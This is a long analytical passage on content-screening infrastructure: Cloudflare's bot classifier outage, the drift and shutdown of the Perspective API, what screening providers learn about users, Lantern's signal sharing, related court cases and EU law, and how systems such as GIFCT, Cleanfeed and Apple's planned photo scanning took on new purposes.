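Staged release works less well against faults that harm only a few people. Suppose a provider tries a new classifier on 10,000 requests, of which the old version would have blocked about 100. Chance could easily move that number up or down by ten. If the new version blocks every request from a group that sends 0.1% of the traffic, it adds only about ten blocks, and the provider may well not notice. To catch the fault, the provider would need test cases from that group or a much larger first stage.

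### The classifier that took websites down

Sixteen months after CrowdStrike's outage, Cloudflare had one with a similar cause, but this time the faulty file belonged to a classifier. The classifier, part of Cloudflare's Bot Management product, scores how likely a request is to come from a program rather than a person. It bases its score on a list of traits, called features, and Cloudflare sends a new list to its whole network every few minutes.

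On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions filled a list of features used by Cloudflare's software with duplicates. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince (2025), wrote in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that the software could handle 200 features and normally used about 60. The faulty list exceeded that limit and went to every machine. For a while good and bad lists alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and the last services recovered after more than five and a half hours. The outage also affected ChatGPT and Claude, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

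Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its software at the time, and the two versions failed differently. The new one returned error pages. The old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots also blocked large numbers of real visitors. The second failure is harder to guard against because a deployer can program its application to switch providers when it receives an error, but a wrong score looks like any other score.

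Like CrowdStrike, Cloudflare had staged its software releases but not its configuration changes. Cloudflare acknowledged this gap after another configuration change caused a second outage on 5 December. By May 2026 it had started releasing most such changes gradually. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* also describes a third option besides failing open or closed, called "fail stale", in which software that cannot read a new file keeps using the last good one. If there is no good file either, Bot Management now fails open so that websites stay online. A provider that screens for CSAM could sensibly also fall back on the last good file, but fail closed if it has none.

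Faults that don't crash anything can last much longer. In spring 2026, Cloudflare found that problems with two of its bot detections had affected some customers since before 1 April. It turned the detections off and started restoring them in phases on 18 May, according to Cloudflare's *Bot Management Issues* (2026).

### How Perspective changed without notice

A provider may also deliberately change a classifier without telling its customers. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective, retrained the service from time to time, often with good reason, since insults and coded language change. It announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all. Users could not stay on an old version.

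Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how much Perspective's scores had changed. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 text openings that researchers use to test whether language models continue them with abuse. Its creators had scored the openings with Perspective before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, the number above 0.5, the cut-off for "toxic", fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They report a 49% drop, although their counts give 46%. About 10,000 openings moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way.

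A deployer that blocked everything above 0.5 would have blocked 22% of this text with the old version and 12% with the new one, without changing its settings. We cannot tell from rescoring which version was better, because the new one may have caused fewer wrong blocks, missed more abuse, or both.

The changes also distorted comparisons between AI models. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, had used Perspective to rank 37 language models by how often they produced toxic text. It scored each model only once, when the model joined the benchmark. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the models' outputs in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The scores of 13 models changed, and 24 models moved in the ranking, including one OpenAI model that climbed from 35th place to 23rd. The least toxic models hardly moved, but others had looked worse than newer models partly because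 HELM had scored them with an older version of Perspective.

The usual remedy is version pinning. The provider keeps each version available under a fixed name, and a deployer tests a new version on its own traffic before switching. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that OpenAI's moderation endpoint has the same weakness as Perspective, because OpenAI may change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest". Changing the model can also interrupt the service. When OpenAI introduced its current moderation model, developers in the forum thread *Content Moderation API throwing Internal Server Errors* complained of sudden errors and new request limits, even when using the older text model.

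When applications pin a version, a correction no longer reaches all of them at once. If Google had fixed Perspective's inflated German scores in a new version, a news site pinned to the old one would have kept removing too many German comments. A provider can reduce this problem by announcing what each version corrects and setting an expiry date for the old one.

If a provider doesn't offer version pinning, a deployer can at least detect changes. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmarks keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. A deployer could send the same thousand items to its provider every week and investigate if the scores change.

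### How Perspective ends

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as Vox Media had built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. The company offers no direct help with moving to another service. It stopped handling requests for access or higher limits after February 2026, and existing users had about ten months left to find a replacement.

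Hartmann and colleagues examined researchers' dependence on Perspective and found 241 papers that used or studied it. In 29 of these, researchers used it to filter text before training language models, and in 61 they used it to evaluate such models. It was free, fast and easy to use, and it covered 18 languages. Once a few major benchmarks relied on it, other researchers needed it to get comparable results. Hartmann and colleagues admit that they could document so many faults partly because Jigsaw had published more about its tool than its competitors had about theirs.

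When a site replaces Perspective with another classifier, it cannot keep its old threshold for removing comments, such as 0.7, because Perspective's scores have no fixed meaning outside the service. The safest way to choose a new threshold is to run both services on the same comments for some weeks and find one that gives acceptable results, which is possible only while Perspective still works. After the closure, the site also won't be able to rescore an old comment to examine a disputed removal, and will have only the scores and settings it saved.

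The obvious replacements for Perspective have some of the same problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it may repeat some of Perspective's mistakes. It also covers only seven languages. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, like Perspective, is controlled by one company. A classifier that deployers can download and run themselves would at least remain usable if its maker lost interest, although somebody would still have to retrain it as language changed.

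Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so researchers will have a fixed record for comparison. They have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the instructions it gave the people who labelled their training data. They also propose ten requirements for a successor to Perspective. A company can also hand over a service instead of closing it. In 2022 Meta transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to the nonprofit MLCommons.

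## What screening providers learn about users

Each request to Perspective contained text that somebody had written, usually for a website. Unless the website turned on the "doNotStore" option, Jigsaw could keep the text and use it to improve the service. The writer had no say in this and may never have heard of Jigsaw. How much a screening provider learns about these writers depends mainly on what the deployer sends.

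### What leaves the deployer

| Design | What the provider receives | What the provider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer runs a classifier on its own machines | Nothing about users | Nothing about users |
| Deployer downloads a hash list and does the matching | Nothing, unless the deployer reports matches | Only the reported matches |
| Deployer sends hashes for the provider to look up | One hash per picture | Whether the picture is on the list, and whether anyone has sent it before |
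| Deployer sends content to a hosted classifier | The full prompt, image or output | Everything in it |
| Deployer also sends a code for each user | The content and a stable code | One person's history in that application |

A hash hides a picture only from someone who doesn't already have it. A provider that had hashed a large collection of ordinary photographs could recognise any of them among the lookups it received. Embeddings can reveal even more. In 2023, researchers at Cornell University reconstructed 92% of short texts word for word from their embeddings. A provider that deletes a picture but keeps its embedding still holds information about the picture, though the Cornell result doesn't prove that anyone could rebuild a picture from the embeddings that Hive computes.

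A full prompt often reveals more about the user than the suspicious sentence alone. The last message in a conversation may make no sense without the earlier ones, so a deployer that wants an accurate verdict has a reason to send those too.

### What one provider could link

Suppose a woman uses a photo editor, a dating service and a chatbot for people with depression, and all three send content to the same screening provider. If the provider can tell that the content comes from one person, it could know about all three parts of her life, while each company knows about only one.

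User codes can make this easy. OpenAI advises developers to hash an email address or username before sending it as a safety identifier, so that OpenAI doesn't receive the original. But if all three companies apply the same standard hash function to the woman's email address, they will get the same code. The provider could then join her records without knowing who she is. It could probably identify her too, by hashing a list of known addresses and looking for her code. An ordinary computer could hash a billion addresses in minutes.

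A deployer can prevent this by giving each user a random code, or by mixing a secret key into the hash so that its codes match no other deployer's. The provider may still be able to link a user's accounts through the content she uploads. If she uploads the same portrait to the photo editor and the dating service, the two copies will have nearly identical perceptual hashes.

OpenAI asks for the codes to trace misuse to one person, and its guidance doesn't mention joining records from different applications. A provider might have a good reason to join them, because it would help catch an abuser who moves between applications, but no single deployer could see it happening.

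### Retention, training and human review

In 2025, OpenAI's developer documentation stated that its moderation endpoint kept no content and that OpenAI did not train on what developers sent there. Microsoft said much the same about Azure AI Content Safety, except that it stored customers' lists of blocked terms. Amazon said that Bedrock, which includes its Guardrails, neither stored prompts and outputs nor used them for training.

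The model behind the application may have different terms from the screening service. OpenAI normally kept prompts and outputs from its language models for up to 30 days to look for abuse, though it let some customers arrange for no retention. Even for those customers, it kept any image that its scanner flagged as possible CSAM so that a person could review it. OpenAI says its staff review content only after a classifier has flagged it, and that only trained experts can see the material.

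A court can override a provider's promise to delete user data. In May 2025, a federal judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered ChatGPT conversations and many developers' traffic, and OpenAI had to keep complying until late September. Customers with a no-retention agreement were unaffected because OpenAI had no logs of their outputs to preserve.

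### When OpenAI acts on a developer's users

If OpenAI sees someone trying to create or upload CSAM through another company's application, it tells the developer, who can then ban that user. It bans developers who fail to deal with a persistent pattern of such behaviour. It also reports the user to NCMEC, and says these reports cover requests as well as uploads. A user can therefore be reported for a prompt that the model refused.

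A report to NCMEC may include the user's own words. A Tech Coalition working group that included leading AI companies designed a template for reporting AI-generated CSAM to NCMEC, and the Tech Coalition says the template includes prompts and outputs. So text that a person types into a small company's application can reach OpenAI, NCMEC and the police, and the small company may first hear about it from OpenAI.

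This arrangement helps developers with no reviewers, who might otherwise never notice the abuse. It also gives them a strong reason to ban anyone OpenAI names, since they could lose access to the model their product runs on if they ignore the warnings. Some cases are harder to judge. OpenAI also bans people who try to get its models to write stories that put minors in sexual or abusive situations, and reports them to NCMEC if apparent CSAM is involved. A developer that bans the same person should know whether the case involved apparent CSAM or only an attempt to generate such stories.

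### How Lantern passes on suspicion

OpenAI sends each notice to a single developer, whereas Lantern, which the Tech Coalition launched in 2023, lets many companies warn one another. A company that finds child sexual exploitation on its service can upload a signal to Lantern, and the others can search their own services for related activity.

A signal in the Lantern program may be a hash, a web address, a keyword, an AI prompt or information about an account. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023), which the Tech Coalition commissioned, notes that account information can include a person's name, date of birth, gender and contact details. The mix of signals changed sharply between the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024* and its *Lantern transparency report 2025*.

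| Signals uploaded or shared | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 141,923 | 574,702 |
| Hashes | 101,285 | 369,230 |
| Keywords and AI prompts | 367 | 32,729 |
| Account information | 52,761 | 6,941 |
| Total | 296,336 | 983,602 |

The total number of signals more than tripled, while account information, the most sensitive kind, fell by 87% to less than 1% of them. That is good for privacy, but the Tech Coalition wants to reverse the decline. It is encouraging companies to share several signals about each offender so that other companies are more likely to find a match.

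At the end of 2025, Lantern had 31 participants: 28 technology companies, and three financial institutions that can receive signals but not contribute them. The Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* put the number at 35 in 2026, including OpenAI. Applicants must have public rules, a way for users to appeal and staff who can review signals by hand. They must also sign a legal agreement with the other participants. Governments, police, charities and researchers cannot join. One company that took part in 2024 declined to let the Tech Coalition name it, so users cannot be sure which companies may receive information about them.

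Before sharing a signal, a company must confirm that the law, its own published terms and the Lantern agreement allow it to. The signal must relate to a breach of the company's rules against child sexual exploitation, and sharing it must be necessary and proportionate. The company labels the type of abuse, rates its severity and states whether it has reviewed the case.

The recipient must then look for a violation of its own rules before it acts. In a small 2024 trial, one platform gave another the usernames of people it had confirmed as offenders, and the second platform took action against 73.5% of them. The rest may have included unused accounts, accounts with too little evidence, and names that belonged to somebody else. If the second platform had banned everyone on the list, about a quarter of the bans would have been based only on the first platform's findings.

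Lantern itself does not automate enforcement, but as with the GIFCT database, this does not rule out automation by its members. BSR found that most participants checked signals by hand but warned that others might act on them automatically. In 2025, 22 companies used Lantern through a web interface and five through a direct software connection, which would make automation easier. The Tech Coalition wants more companies to connect directly.

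Participants reported taking action against 31,504 accounts in 2025, down from 102,082 in 2024, even though the number of companies reporting results rose from ten to 26. The drop in account signals may explain part of the difference. The Tech Coalition cautions that year-to-year changes also reflect how companies use signals and count results. It describes its figures as a minimum because companies report voluntarily and the figures exclude actions taken by the company that shared the signal.

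These figures don't show how many of the accounts belonged to innocent people. BSR suggested in 2023 that Lantern publish the number of unsubstantiated signals and wrongful account removals. The Tech Coalition's main measures for 2025 count accounts, content and web addresses acted on, but not mistakes. It also reports that companies deleted 44,210 signals that year, 453 of them about accounts, but the total combines signals that turned out not to belong with those whose retention period had ended.

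BSR also warned that when companies act on shared signals, a person could lose accounts on several services, without notice, for something that supposedly happened on another. BSR thought LGBT people, sex workers and people of colour were among those more likely to face false accusations. Only the company that shared the signal can delete it, and it can do so if the person wins an appeal there. Deleting the signal does not by itself restore accounts that other companies have closed.

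Some of Lantern's safeguards go further than those of older systems. Since 2025, companies must take extra care to check that sharing is necessary when a signal concerns a child who appears to have abused another child, and the Tech Coalition helps them limit the signal to the company directly concerned. Participants must tell the Tech Coalition about any government request for Lantern data within 14 days, according to BSR, and three companies reported requests in 2024. Lantern is weakest on outside inspection. When the Tech Coalition launched Lantern, it said it had carried out nine of BSR's 19 recommendations but was still exploring whether outside audits and researcher access were possible.

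### Two warnings from antivirus

VirusTotal's paying customers can download files that others upload, so an organisation's documents can reach strangers without its knowledge. In August 2017, the security consultancy DirectDefense reported finding companies' internal files, including passwords and access keys for cloud services, on a public scanning service. DirectDefense traced the files to a security product from Carbon Black. Carbon Black replied that its product sent files to such services only if customers turned on an optional feature, and that it warned them of the risk. If both accounts are right, an administrator who turned on that feature to have suspicious files checked could expose colleagues' documents.

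One of VirusTotal's own employees made the same kind of mistake in 2023, accidentally uploading to the service a list of about 5,600 customers, including people at American and German intelligence agencies. VirusTotal removed the list within an hour. An AI screening provider that passes difficult prompts to other companies for a second opinion would create a similar risk, particularly if the deployer had agreed to only one recipient.

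The second warning is about a provider that its customers' government distrusts. Kaspersky's products, like those of its rivals, can send suspicious files to the company for analysis. In October 2017, American newspapers reported that Russian government hackers had used Kaspersky's software to find secret hacking tools on the home computer of a National Security Agency (NSA) worker. Kaspersky replied that in 2014 its software had correctly detected the tools as malware and uploaded an archive containing them and documents with classification markings. It said that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered the archive deleted and that nobody had passed it on.

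Outsiders could not fully check either account, but in both, an antivirus product doing its normal job sent secret files from an American home to a company in Moscow. The Department of Homeland Security had already ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products that September, and Congress wrote the ban on federal use into law in December. Kaspersky later moved the processing of many customers' data to Switzerland and opened centres where officials and business customers could inspect its source code.

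These steps did not satisfy the United States. In June 2024, the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to new American customers from 20 July and from updating existing products after 29 September. The department based the ban mainly on what the company could do. Russian law could compel Kaspersky to cooperate, its software had deep access to customers' computers, and it could install malicious code or withhold updates. Inspecting source code doesn't address that concern, because a government's power to compel a company doesn't depend on the company's code. Deployers that use a foreign screening provider face the same concern about their users' prompts, and may have as little time to replace the provider if it is banned.

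### When a private search becomes a government search

The US Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. A company can therefore scan its users' files without a warrant, unless it acts as the government's agent. Federal law requires companies to report CSAM that they know about but does not require them to look for it. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), a federal appeals court relied partly on that distinction when it held that Yahoo and Facebook had acted as private parties. A law that required scanning could weaken the argument that companies act as private parties and give defendants grounds to have the evidence thrown out.

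Even after a lawful private search, the government may conduct an unlawful search by looking at more than the company did. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter had matched one of four pictures attached to an email. AOL sent the whole email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four. The appeals court held that NCMEC, though formally a private nonprofit, counted as a government body or agent because federal law gives it special duties and powers. The court also held that NCMEC had gone beyond AOL's search by opening the email. Courts later allowed the evidence because the investigators had acted in good faith.

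In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software recognised four email attachments as copies of images that its employees had previously judged to be CSAM, and Google reported them without anyone opening them. A police officer then looked at them without a warrant. The appeals court overturned the conviction. It held that the officer's viewing was an unlawful search because it revealed exactly what the pictures showed, while Google had learned only that they matched the earlier images.

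Other appeals courts disagree. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the court allowed a similar search because a hash match made it virtually certain what the officer would find. That reasoning would be hard to apply to a classifier. Reviewers confirmed only 72% of the high-confidence flags from OpenAI's tool at fal.

Protecting users' privacy can make prosecution harder. If an employee looks at a flagged picture before the company reports it, the police can usually look at the same picture without a warrant, and an innocent parent may avoid being reported. But this means a stranger sees a family's private photograph. If nobody at the company looks, the police may need a warrant, which adds a judge's oversight but takes time.

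### The EU's temporary permission

The EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages even from the company that carries them, so messaging services need a legal exception to scan for CSAM voluntarily. The EU created a temporary exception in 2021. It expired on 3 April 2026, before the EU had agreed on a permanent law, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

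The Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records that member states approved a replacement on 23 July. As of the end of 2026, it allows messaging services to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily, but only until 3 April 2028. At the European Parliament's insistence, it excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

The gap lasted more than 15 weeks, and the harm it did is disputed. The centre-right EPP Group's *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* estimated that up to 55,000 reports of child abuse were missed each day. That figure is probably far too high for Europe alone, since NCMEC received about 20.5 million reports worldwide in 2024, or 56,000 a day. Opponents object to the scanning itself. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, called it "warrantless, error-prone mass surveillance"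 in remarks quoted by Euronews (2025) about the member states' plan for a permanent law.

The exception covers services that carry messages between people. A conversation with a chatbot would ordinarily fall outside it, so a deployer that screens prompts must rely mainly on the EU's general data protection law. If the application also lets users message one another, the deployer may need the exception to screen those messages.

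### Ways to send less, and what they cost

A deployer that runs the provider's classifier locally sends the provider nothing, so the provider relies entirely on deployers to report mistakes. An auditor would have to visit each deployer, and some may be running old versions. Publishing a classifier so that anyone can run it also lets abusers test images against it in private until one passes.

Private matching lets a deployer check a hash against a provider's list without either side revealing what it holds. One method relies on the fact that raising a number to two secret powers gives the same result in either order. Real systems use enormous numbers, but the steps work with small ones if both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 23:

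1. The deployer's picture has the hash 3. The deployer raises it to its secret power, 5, which gives 243. The remainder is 13, and it sends that to the provider.
2. The provider raises 13 to its own secret power, 7, and returns the remainder, 9. It also sends its list, with every entry raised to the power 7.
3. The deployer cancels its own secret power by raising 9 to the power 9, which leaves 2.
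4. If the list contains the same picture, its entry is also 2, because 3 to the power 7 leaves a remainder of 2. The deployer has found a match.

The provider saw only 13, and the deployer saw only a disguised list. But the method finds only identical hashes, because two perceptual hashes that differ by a single bit become unrelated numbers. The threshold that catches resized copies therefore no longer works. Other methods can compare similar hashes privately, but they need more computation.

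In 2021, Apple proposed a more elaborate system for photographs that users stored in iCloud. It used a perceptual hash designed to give near-copies the same value. Apple would have learned nothing about an account until the account had about 30 matches. Human reviewers would then have checked small versions of the matching pictures before Apple reported anyone. Within weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted the hash function from Apple's software and made unrelated images with identical hashes. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

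Private matching also makes a list harder to audit, because users cannot see what it contains. In 2023, Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer designed partial solutions. One lets users verify that named outside groups have approved the whole list. Another lets the provider prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list, without revealing the entries. Neither proves that the approving groups judged every picture correctly.

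Deleting data quickly protects users from leaks, court orders and curious employees, but it can destroy the evidence needed for an appeal. If a user complains two weeks after a block, and the provider has since deleted the blocked picture and retrained its classifier, nobody can explain the original score. A reasonable compromise is for the deployer to keep the blocked item until the appeal deadline passes, while the provider keeps only the score, the date and the classifier's version number. If that version is still available, the deployer can run the item through it again.

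This compromise does not work for suspected CSAM, which a deployer cannot lawfully keep in case the user appeals. US law does require companies to preserve the material they report to NCMEC so that investigators can use it, and in 2024 the required period rose from 90 days to a year.

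## How screening systems take on new purposes

The software that finds known abuse images works just as well on other pictures. A company that can already scan, keep and report one kind of material can start on another with little extra work. Critics use the term "mission creep" when a system expands beyond its original purpose in this way.

Screening systems take on new purposes for four reasons. Adding a category takes little effort once a system is running, a crisis creates demand for quick action, and courts and governments want to use tools that already exist. Vague categories can also be interpreted more broadly, so a provider can block new kinds of material without changing its written rules.

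### How a crisis widened GIFCT's criteria

The founding members of GIFCT had no agreed definition of terrorism when they set up their database. GIFCT (2021) explained that they therefore accepted only images and videos from groups and people on a United Nations sanctions list. In practice, nearly all the material came from al-Qaeda, the Taliban, Islamic State and similar groups.

On 15 March 2019, a gunman who belonged to none of these groups livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Members created a separate section of the database for his material. GIFCT said they did this because copies were spreading quickly across platforms and New Zealand's authorities had declared the footage illegal. In April, GIFCT turned this emergency measure into a standing procedure for footage that attackers make of murder or attempted murder.

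The procedure covers "mass violence" as well as terrorism, so members do not have to establish a political motive. They have since used it for livestreamed attacks on a bank in Louisville, Kentucky, and a high school in Perry, Iowa. Material from such incidents made up 6.7% of the database in July 2021 and about 13% at the end of 2024.

The next change addressed a complaint about the original list. Many people consulted for BSR's human rights assessment of GIFCT said that the database focused too heavily on Islamist extremism and neglected white supremacists. GIFCT's research network, GNET (2021), pointed out that even an unbiased sanctions list could produce this result. The United Nations sanctions a group only when its acts seem serious enough for international condemnation, and the acts of many violent groups never do.

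Manifestos were the clearest gap. The database's criteria excluded those of Anders Breivik, the Christchurch attacker and the man who killed shoppers in El Paso, Texas, in 2019, although each of the later attackers had cited an earlier one. The database also could not handle PDF files, so GIFCT needed new technology as well as new criteria. After interviewing every member and commissioning papers from outside experts, it decided in 2021 to add manifestos, branded propaganda and links to terrorist material. Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a critic, said the expansion made transparency and accountability more urgent (Culliford, 2021).

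GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) sets out the resulting criteria. Material from a group that is not on the sanctions list, and not linked to a qualifying attack, must meet four conditions:

- A government body did not produce it.
- It carries a logo, slogan or other sign of a violent extremist group or movement.
- Hatred of people for a characteristic such as race, religion or sex is central to the producer's ideology.
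- The content itself calls for violence.

These conditions are fairly strict. They exclude propaganda by state armies, as well as violent groups whose hatred targets politicians rather than a protected group.

The role of labels changed too. In 2021, every label for a type of behaviour, such as glorifying terrorist acts, applied only to material from the sanctions list. By the end of 2024, GIFCT described these labels as a separate basis for adding material to the database. It presented this as a move from a narrow list to a more flexible framework based on behaviour.

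Adding attack footage and manifestos is easy to defend. Members can identify footage of a particular attack, and experts helped GIFCT choose the manifestos. The manifestos also changed the contents very little, since text from PDFs made up only about 200 of the 408,000 items at the end of 2024. Behaviour labels carry more risk because companies have to interpret terms such as "glorification". GIFCT's published figures do not sort entries by ideology, so outsiders cannot tell whether the wider criteria reduced the original bias.

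GIFCT consulted widely, but it is an industry body and its member companies hold the seats on its board. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has called such arrangements "content cartels".

### How a court reused Britain's blocking system

BT, Britain's largest internet provider, introduced a filter called Cleanfeed in 2004 to block child abuse images hosted abroad, according to Open Rights Group's *Cleanfeed*. The filter used a list of web addresses from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF). Seven years later, six film studios asked the High Court to make BT use the same technology against a piracy site.

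The studios had won a case against the site Newzbin in 2010. The site shut down, but a copy called Newzbin2 soon opened outside the court's reach. The studios then turned to a 2003 law that nobody had yet used successfully (Meale, 2011, *NewzBin2*). It lets the court issue an order against a service provider that knows someone is using its service to infringe copyright.

BT argued that its customers were using Newzbin2, not BT's own service, to infringe copyright, and that it did not know about particular infringements. It also warned that other copyright owners would flood it with requests. On 28 July 2011, Mr Justice Arnold rejected these arguments. He expected the cost of going to court to limit future cases to the worst offenders. *Copyright industry obtains court injunction against BT to block website* (2011), from the campaign group EDRi, called the ruling a dangerous precedent.

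SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011) reproduces the final order, which gave BT 14 days to act and allowed it to comply by using Cleanfeed. BT also had to block any further addresses the studios sent it for the site the judge had approved as a target, and the studios did not have to ask him each time.

BT's prediction was partly right. In 2014, the luxury brand Cartier and other companies won the first such order for trade marks, according to Bird & Bird's *Supreme Court rules costs of website blocking orders*. In 2017, the Premier League won an order to block servers that illegally streamed football matches, and the list of targets changed during the season.

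The Cartier case also shows how cheap it is to extend an existing system. BT had spent more than a million pounds on its original blocking system. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Supreme Court observed in 2018 that most system costs "would be incurred in any event for other reasons", such as blocking child abuse images. The remaining question was who should pay for each additional block.

WILMap, a Stanford University database of internet law, records that the court made the trade mark owners cover the cost of setting up each block, keeping it up to date, and dealing with any liability if it malfunctioned through no fault of the internet provider. This gives companies a reason to consider carefully whether to request another block. In an earlier ruling in the case, the court had also agreed that blocking orders should expire after two years so that someone checks whether they are still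 valid, according to Open Rights Group's *Victory on Supreme Court web blocking judgement*.

Piracy is very different from child abuse, but the process for approving this extension was better than most. A judge heard BT's objections in public, applied an existing law and published his reasons. The court extended the use of BT's technology without changing the IWF list that BT had built it to enforce, or the criteria for that list.

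### How antivirus products came to block unwanted programs

At first, antivirus companies looked for programs that damaged computers or stole data. In the early 2000s, they also had to decide what to do about adware, which displays advertisements and often comes bundled with free software. Its makers said users had agreed to install it, and objected when security products called it spyware. McAfee and other companies adopted a milder label, "potentially unwanted program".

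They had good reason to warn users about some of these programs. In 2006, the adware company Zango agreed to pay $3 million to settle US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had installed software deceptively. Zango later sued Kaspersky for blocking its programs and lost. In 2009, a federal appeals court held that US law protects the makers of filtering software when they block material they consider "otherwise objectionable". One judge warned that a company could abuse such broad protection to block competitors.

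In October 2016, the security company Malwarebytes widened its criteria for unwanted programs and began flagging two products from a rival, Enigma Software. Enigma alleged that Malwarebytes was trying to harm a competitor, which Malwarebytes denied. In 2019, the same appeals court held that the law does not protect a company that blocks a rival's software for anticompetitive reasons. It let Enigma's case continue without deciding why Malwarebytes had flagged the products.

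Microsoft widened its protection in 2015 by giving business customers the option to block unwanted programs, and in 2021 it turned this blocking on by default for home users of Windows 10. One of its published grounds for blocking a program is "poor industry reputation", which means other trusted security companies detect the program. If several of those companies widen their criteria, Microsoft may therefore block more programs without changing its own rules.

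Warning users about deceptive software is reasonable, especially when they can override the warning. But "unwanted" depends on what each user wants, and nobody outside the antivirus companies had to approve the category or its later extensions. Users who see a separate label can at least learn that the program may not be malicious, which they can't do if the product reports only "threat blocked".

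### Why Apple dropped its photo-scanning plan

In 2021, Apple planned to check photographs for CSAM as they were being uploaded to iCloud. Software on each phone would have compared the photographs with a hash list that Apple supplied. Even before the system started, critics feared that a government could demand that Apple add political or religious images to the list.

Apple promised to refuse government requests to scan for other purposes, according to ITPro's *Apple says it will reject government requests*. It also said it would use only hashes submitted by child-safety organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions, so that no single government could control the list. Neither commitment satisfied opponents. EFF quoted a speaker from the digital rights group Access Now, who said governments could use existing laws to demand such scanning.

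After abandoning the plan, Apple (2023) made much the same argument in a letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign. The company wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance" and asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political activity. It added that a design made for one government could lead others to demand scans for new kinds of data. It also worried that scanning would give data thieves new ways to get in and would harm innocent people.

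Apple never launched its system, so no government ever widened it. The letter is therefore a prediction, though BT's experience makes it plausible. During the same period, Apple did widen a different scanner, Communication Safety, which warns children about nude images. Apple extended it from still images to videos and turned it on by default for children's accounts. The risk is smaller with this feature because the phone does the analysis and Apple does not receive the pictures.

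Dropping the plan also had a downside. The West Virginia Attorney General's *West Virginia lawsuit against Apple for allowing child sexual abuse materials* contrasts Apple's 267 reports of such material in 2023 with Google's 1.47 million and Meta's more than 30.6 million. The gap is too large to ignore, though the figures do not measure how much material Apple missed, because the companies run different services.

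West Virginia sued Apple in February 2026, asking a court to require effective CSAM detection, according to MacRumors' *Apple Sued by West Virginia for Allegedly Allowing CSAM Distribution Through iCloud* (2026). BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported in July that a judge had dismissed a separate suit over Apple's failure to detect CSAM, but the West Virginia case was continuing. A company that declines to build a scanning tool can still face a demand to build one.

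### Lists that stayed narrow

A screening system can keep to its original purpose as it grows. NCMEC had been adding to its hash list for years when the outside audit found very few entries that did not clearly fit the list's criteria. If NCMEC had let those criteria drift, the auditors should have found far more.

The IWF faced direct pressure to take on other material. *Internet Censorship in the United Kingdom* (McIntyre, 2018) reports that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, suggested in 2008 and again in 2011 that terrorist material be added to the IWF's blocking list. The IWF resisted expanding its remit, mainly because it feared higher costs and damage to its reputation, which could have undermined its work for children. It had already reluctantly taken on some hate speech and adult pornography, but had given up both by mid-2017.

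The law helped the IWF keep its scope narrow because it gave analysts a fairly clear test. But a legal definition was not enough by itself, because hate speech and obscene adult material can also be illegal. *A Human Rights Audit of the Internet Watch Foundation*, by the former chief prosecutor Macdonald, found that analysts could usually recognise child abuse material easily, while identifying illegal adult pornography took complex legal reasoning. Macdonald advised the IWF to deal only with child abuse material.

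Funding and reputation also mattered. Internet companies pay for most of the IWF's work and choose whether to use its blocking list. They had little reason to support an addition that would bring more complaints and legal disputes. In 2009, the IWF left drawings and other non-photographic images off the list, partly because it feared losing popular support.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) added a separate list for non-photographic images of child sexual abuse. Its *Non-photographic child sexual abuse* explains that such images are illegal in Britain but not everywhere, so companies can choose whether to block them. The list held 295 web addresses at the end of 2023.

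Hash lists are also slow to take on new categories, because someone has to find and judge each picture before adding it. The IWF widened its scope much faster when it dealt with entire online discussion groups. In 2003, under pressure from the Home Office, it began requiring members to remove groups that regularly contained abuse images or had names that seemed to condone abuse, even though some of these groups carried mostly legal material.

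People can use a list for a new purpose even when its subject stays the same. Cleanfeed was meant to protect people from accidentally seeing abuse images, and BT deliberately designed it not to record who tried to visit a blocked page. But in 2006, with the IWF's permission, a pilot project covering 2,500 schools began reporting such attempts to the police, which made users potential suspects. Over ten years the project produced 12 reports, two of them false alarms, and led to one criminal charge and one caution. McIntyre considers the reporting disproportionate, and these results support him.

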